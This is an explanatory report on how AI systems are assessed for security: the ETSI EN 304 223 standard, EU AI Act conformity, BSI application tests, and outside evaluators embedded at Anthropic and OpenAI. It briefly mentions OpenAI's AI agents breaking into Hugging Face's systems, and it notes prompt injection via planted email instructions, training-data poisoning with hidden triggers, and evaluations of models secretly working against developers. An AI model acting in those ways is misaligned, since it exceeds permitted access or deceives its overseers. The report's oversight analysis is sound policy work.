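ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard that covers an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it themselves and withdraw conflicting standards. Its 13 principles fall into five phases. Most duties belong to developers, the "system operators" who run the system, or those who control the data, and one company can hold all three roles.

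| Phase | Principles | Mandatory, for example | Recommended, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 to 4 | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Make outputs easy for people to assess |
| Development | 5 to 9 | Test every system before releasing it | Use independent security testers |
| Deployment | 10 | Explain limitations and possible failures to users | Help users contain an incident |
| Maintenance | 11 and 12 | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs, and test again after a major update |
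| End of life | 13 | Delete data and settings securely | Nothing |

A developer could therefore meet every mandatory provision without hiring an outside tester. It could also argue that a retrained model is an update, not a new release, in which case a new security test is only recommended.

Some of the rules suit an AI agent well. A developer that cannot remove a threat, such as prompt injection, must tell the operators, who must tell the users. Operators must also announce a change of model in advance. Other rules are harder to apply to a system without a fixed purpose. The developer may give a system only the permissions its function requires, but for an assistant that does any office task, almost any permission might be useful to some user.

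ETSI also requires systems to withstand attacks but doesn't specify how strong the attacker is, so two assessors could disagree about whether an assistant that follows 1% of planted instructions complies. A companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to the British trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. EN 304 223 names no assessor, sets no interval between assessments and offers no certificate, so a company's statement that it follows the standard may rest on the company's own judgement.

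Germany's Federal Office for Information Security is working on an audit framework that could fill this gap. The draft, called A5, was open for comment until 31 August 2026. According to the security company usd, A5's audit method follows C5, the office's scheme for cloud providers, and the first set of criteria applies to any AI technology or application. If A5 keeps C5's Type 2 reports, an auditor could test whether a developer's protections worked over several months.

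### The AI Act and the intended purpose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest rules for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. It is also generally high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing.

Under the Act, the intended purpose is the use that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Like NIAP's core functionality rule, the Act defines a system's function largely by what its maker writes.

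A program sold for ranking job applicants is clearly high-risk. The accountant's assistant is not sold for that, but someone might ask it to rank applicants. If the developer's instructions rule out recruitment and the accountant's employer uses the assistant for it anyway, the employer can become the provider under the law and take on the provider's duties. Because the developer excluded that use, it does not have to hand over the technical documentation the employer would need, and a small company is unlikely to know any of this.

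Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties that do not depend on an intended purpose. They must document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

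The EU's code of practice for these providers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what this means. They add that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

### Cybersecurity under the Act

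Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Its protections must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, deal with poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. A certificate for one version cannot show that later versions meet this requirement. The Act does not define "appropriate" by a measure such as an attack potential score.

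Providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, but outside bodies assess AI in many regulated products. Webinar slides from the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026), which publishes standards and sells certification, describe the outside assessment as covering the provider's quality management system (with continuing surveillance), the technical documentation, and the models and datasets. After passing, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

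A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that continues to learn can change without one if the provider set out the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. The FDA accepts similar change plans for medical software.

Article 42 connects the Act to product certification. If a high-risk system has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, and the EU has published a reference to that scheme in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements of Article 15 that the certificate covers.

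Suppose a recruitment system has an EUCC certificate for the software that controls access to applicants' files. The certificate could support a presumption that the system is protected against intruders who try to open those files. The provider would have to show separately that the system is protected against poisoned training data, because the laboratory did not examine that threat.

None of this is urgent for providers, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The deadline for the listed uses has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI inside regulated products has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

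Providers can already prepare the process part. EN 18286, a standard for quality management under the EU AI Act, came out in July 2026. BSI promised a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in its announcement, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). That is too broad, since a quality management standard can support a presumption of conformity only with the Act's quality management duty. BSI's slides are more careful and describe certification as one potential avenue.

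### Testing one finished application

An assessor can avoid the problem of unlimited uses by waiting until somebody has chosen a specific use. On 14 October 2026, BSI launched three AI assurance schemes, covering high-risk biometrics, language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language model scheme is for companies that have adapted a model for their own purposes, which might include a bank with a customer chatbot.

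According to its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, BSI tests the application's outputs against defined, measurable criteria in realistic use cases. For the bank's chatbot, a tester can write questions about overdrafts and look up the correct answers, but nobody could do this for a system meant for "any office task". The tester can also weight the questions by how often customers ask them, as ETSI recommended for learned components.

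BSI's testing is meant to show that answers are accurate, relevant, safe and reliable, which is not the same as showing that the application resists attackers. A chatbot could answer every overdraft question correctly and still reveal another customer's balance to someone who worded a request cleverly. The test result also describes the application as BSI tested it, so the result becomes less reliable if the bank switches to a new model.

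A company that passes in BSI's general AI performance service gets a letter confirming the independent testing, according to a BSI brochure (2025). A customer who sees the letter should ask the company which criteria BSI used and how the application scored.

Singapore tried a similar approach earlier. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes tests of 17 applications in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Even though each application had a known use, deciding what to test was "a non-trivial exercise". Twelve of the 17 had a person in the process who might catch a mistake, so the pilot provides less evidence about agents that act alone.

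### Evaluators inside the company

Tests of a finished application reveal little about how the developer trains the underlying model and uses it internally. Since October 2026, a few outsiders have been able to examine these practices.

Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR employees have company computers and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted information.

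Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Instead, the company gives outsiders deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

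METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the first results under the new arrangement. It examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still cannot check the reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

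METR has at least shown that it will publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its own arrangements on 16 November. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what each assessor will do:

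- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

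Apollo's terms are the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them. Six people work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

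Apollo will also assess four claims fixed in advance, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. These claims are the nearest thing here to a Security Target, although they concern OpenAI's models and safeguards during training and internal use. The accountant would learn very little from a favourable report about whether the assistant resists instructions in a stranger's email.

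Critics object that the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes were very narrow, that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

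Assessors' time is also limited. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged relying on AI agents.

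These arrangements are voluntary, and a company can end or narrow them. But an Illinois law of July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Comparing the results with a certificate

| Scheme | What is fixed | Can someone repeat the result? | How depth is measured | Who else recognises it |
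|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Version, settings and claims | Largely, while the version exists | EAL and VAN levels | Members of the CCRA |
| EN 304 223 | The list of duties | Partly, from the organisation's records | No scale | Europe shares the standard, but the standard sets up no system for recognising assessments |
| EU AI Act | The intended purpose and documented system | Partly, from the technical documentation | "Appropriate" to the risk | All EU countries |
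| BSI's language model test | The application and the criteria | Only with the same model version and questions | By the chosen criteria | Whoever trusts BSI |
| Evaluators inside a company | The questions and the period | Not by outsiders, who lack the evidence | By access and time | No agreed standard |

Repeating a result is harder with language models even when nothing is secret, because their answers vary and a second laboratory can expect to reproduce only an approximate rate. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that safety scores can also change with small decisions, such as how testers arrange multiple-choice answers.

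TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, says that few established procedures for AI produce results that are statistically valid, reproducible and traceable enough for conformity assessment. The company has an interest in saying this because it is promoting a partnership that offers such a procedure, but Patel's difficulties with classifiers suggest the same.

The alternatives are weakest at specifying how deep an evaluation goes. An EAL can mislead buyers, but it corresponds to a published list of work. Six people with wide access for a month may learn more than a laboratory working at EAL2, or much less, and no scale exists for comparing the two. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying them.

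### Arguments for and against assessing the process

The main argument for assessing the developer's process is that the assessment can remain valid when the system changes. A laboratory's findings about a model may no longer hold after the developer retrains it, but a finding that the developer tests each model against all known attacks may hold for a year. The assessment covers future versions, as the European scheme's patching procedure does.

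Some weaknesses are also easier to see in the process than in the product. An attacker can plant a few poisoned pages among the billions that a model learns from, and testers of the finished model may never type the words that trigger the effect. ETSI expects developers to discover such poisoning after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where public training data came from. They can then check whether a reported attack affected them.

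Watching a system in use can reveal harm that involves no attack. If a fraudster uses an AI assistant to translate a letter, a laboratory has no attack to score, but an operator who sees one account send the same letter to 3,000 pensioners has good reason to investigate. However, the operator needs permission to read the logs, and the fraudster can spread the work over many accounts.

The main objection is that a good process can still produce an insecure product. Infineon's chips passed evaluations that covered both the chips and the company's development procedures, but their keys were weak for at least five years. Shapiro's complaint that EAL4 was mostly paperwork applies even more strongly to an assessment based only on paperwork.

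Defenders of process assessment can reply that the laboratories that tested Infineon's chips missed the flaw too. An assessor of the process can at least ask how quickly the manufacturer would repair a flaw and warn its customers. The link that *sec-certs* found between careful version tracking and less severe flaws slightly supports process assessment, but customers who have to protect payroll files now need to know whether the version they are using leaks them.

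Another objection is that process assessments also go out of date. METR's findings about Anthropic concern October 2026, and a company can change its testing procedure as easily as its model. An annual audit might miss a month in which staff skipped tests to meet a launch date. Reports that cover a period, such as C5 Type 2 reports, reduce this problem.

Assessors also depend on the organisation they assess. An AI company chooses its evaluators and can redact their evidence, and no certification body supervises these evaluators as one does Common Criteria laboratories. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Banks, to which Anthropic compared itself, have whole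 teams of resident examiners.

Letting outsiders publish their disagreements partly addresses this, as METR's criticism in May showed, and more staff would help with the volume. But neither would give outsiders the redacted evidence, so a government body with the right to see everything would be a stronger safeguard. An official accrediting a system built on one of these models could then rely on that body's judgement, much as officials today rely on a certification body that has read the laboratory's confidential report.
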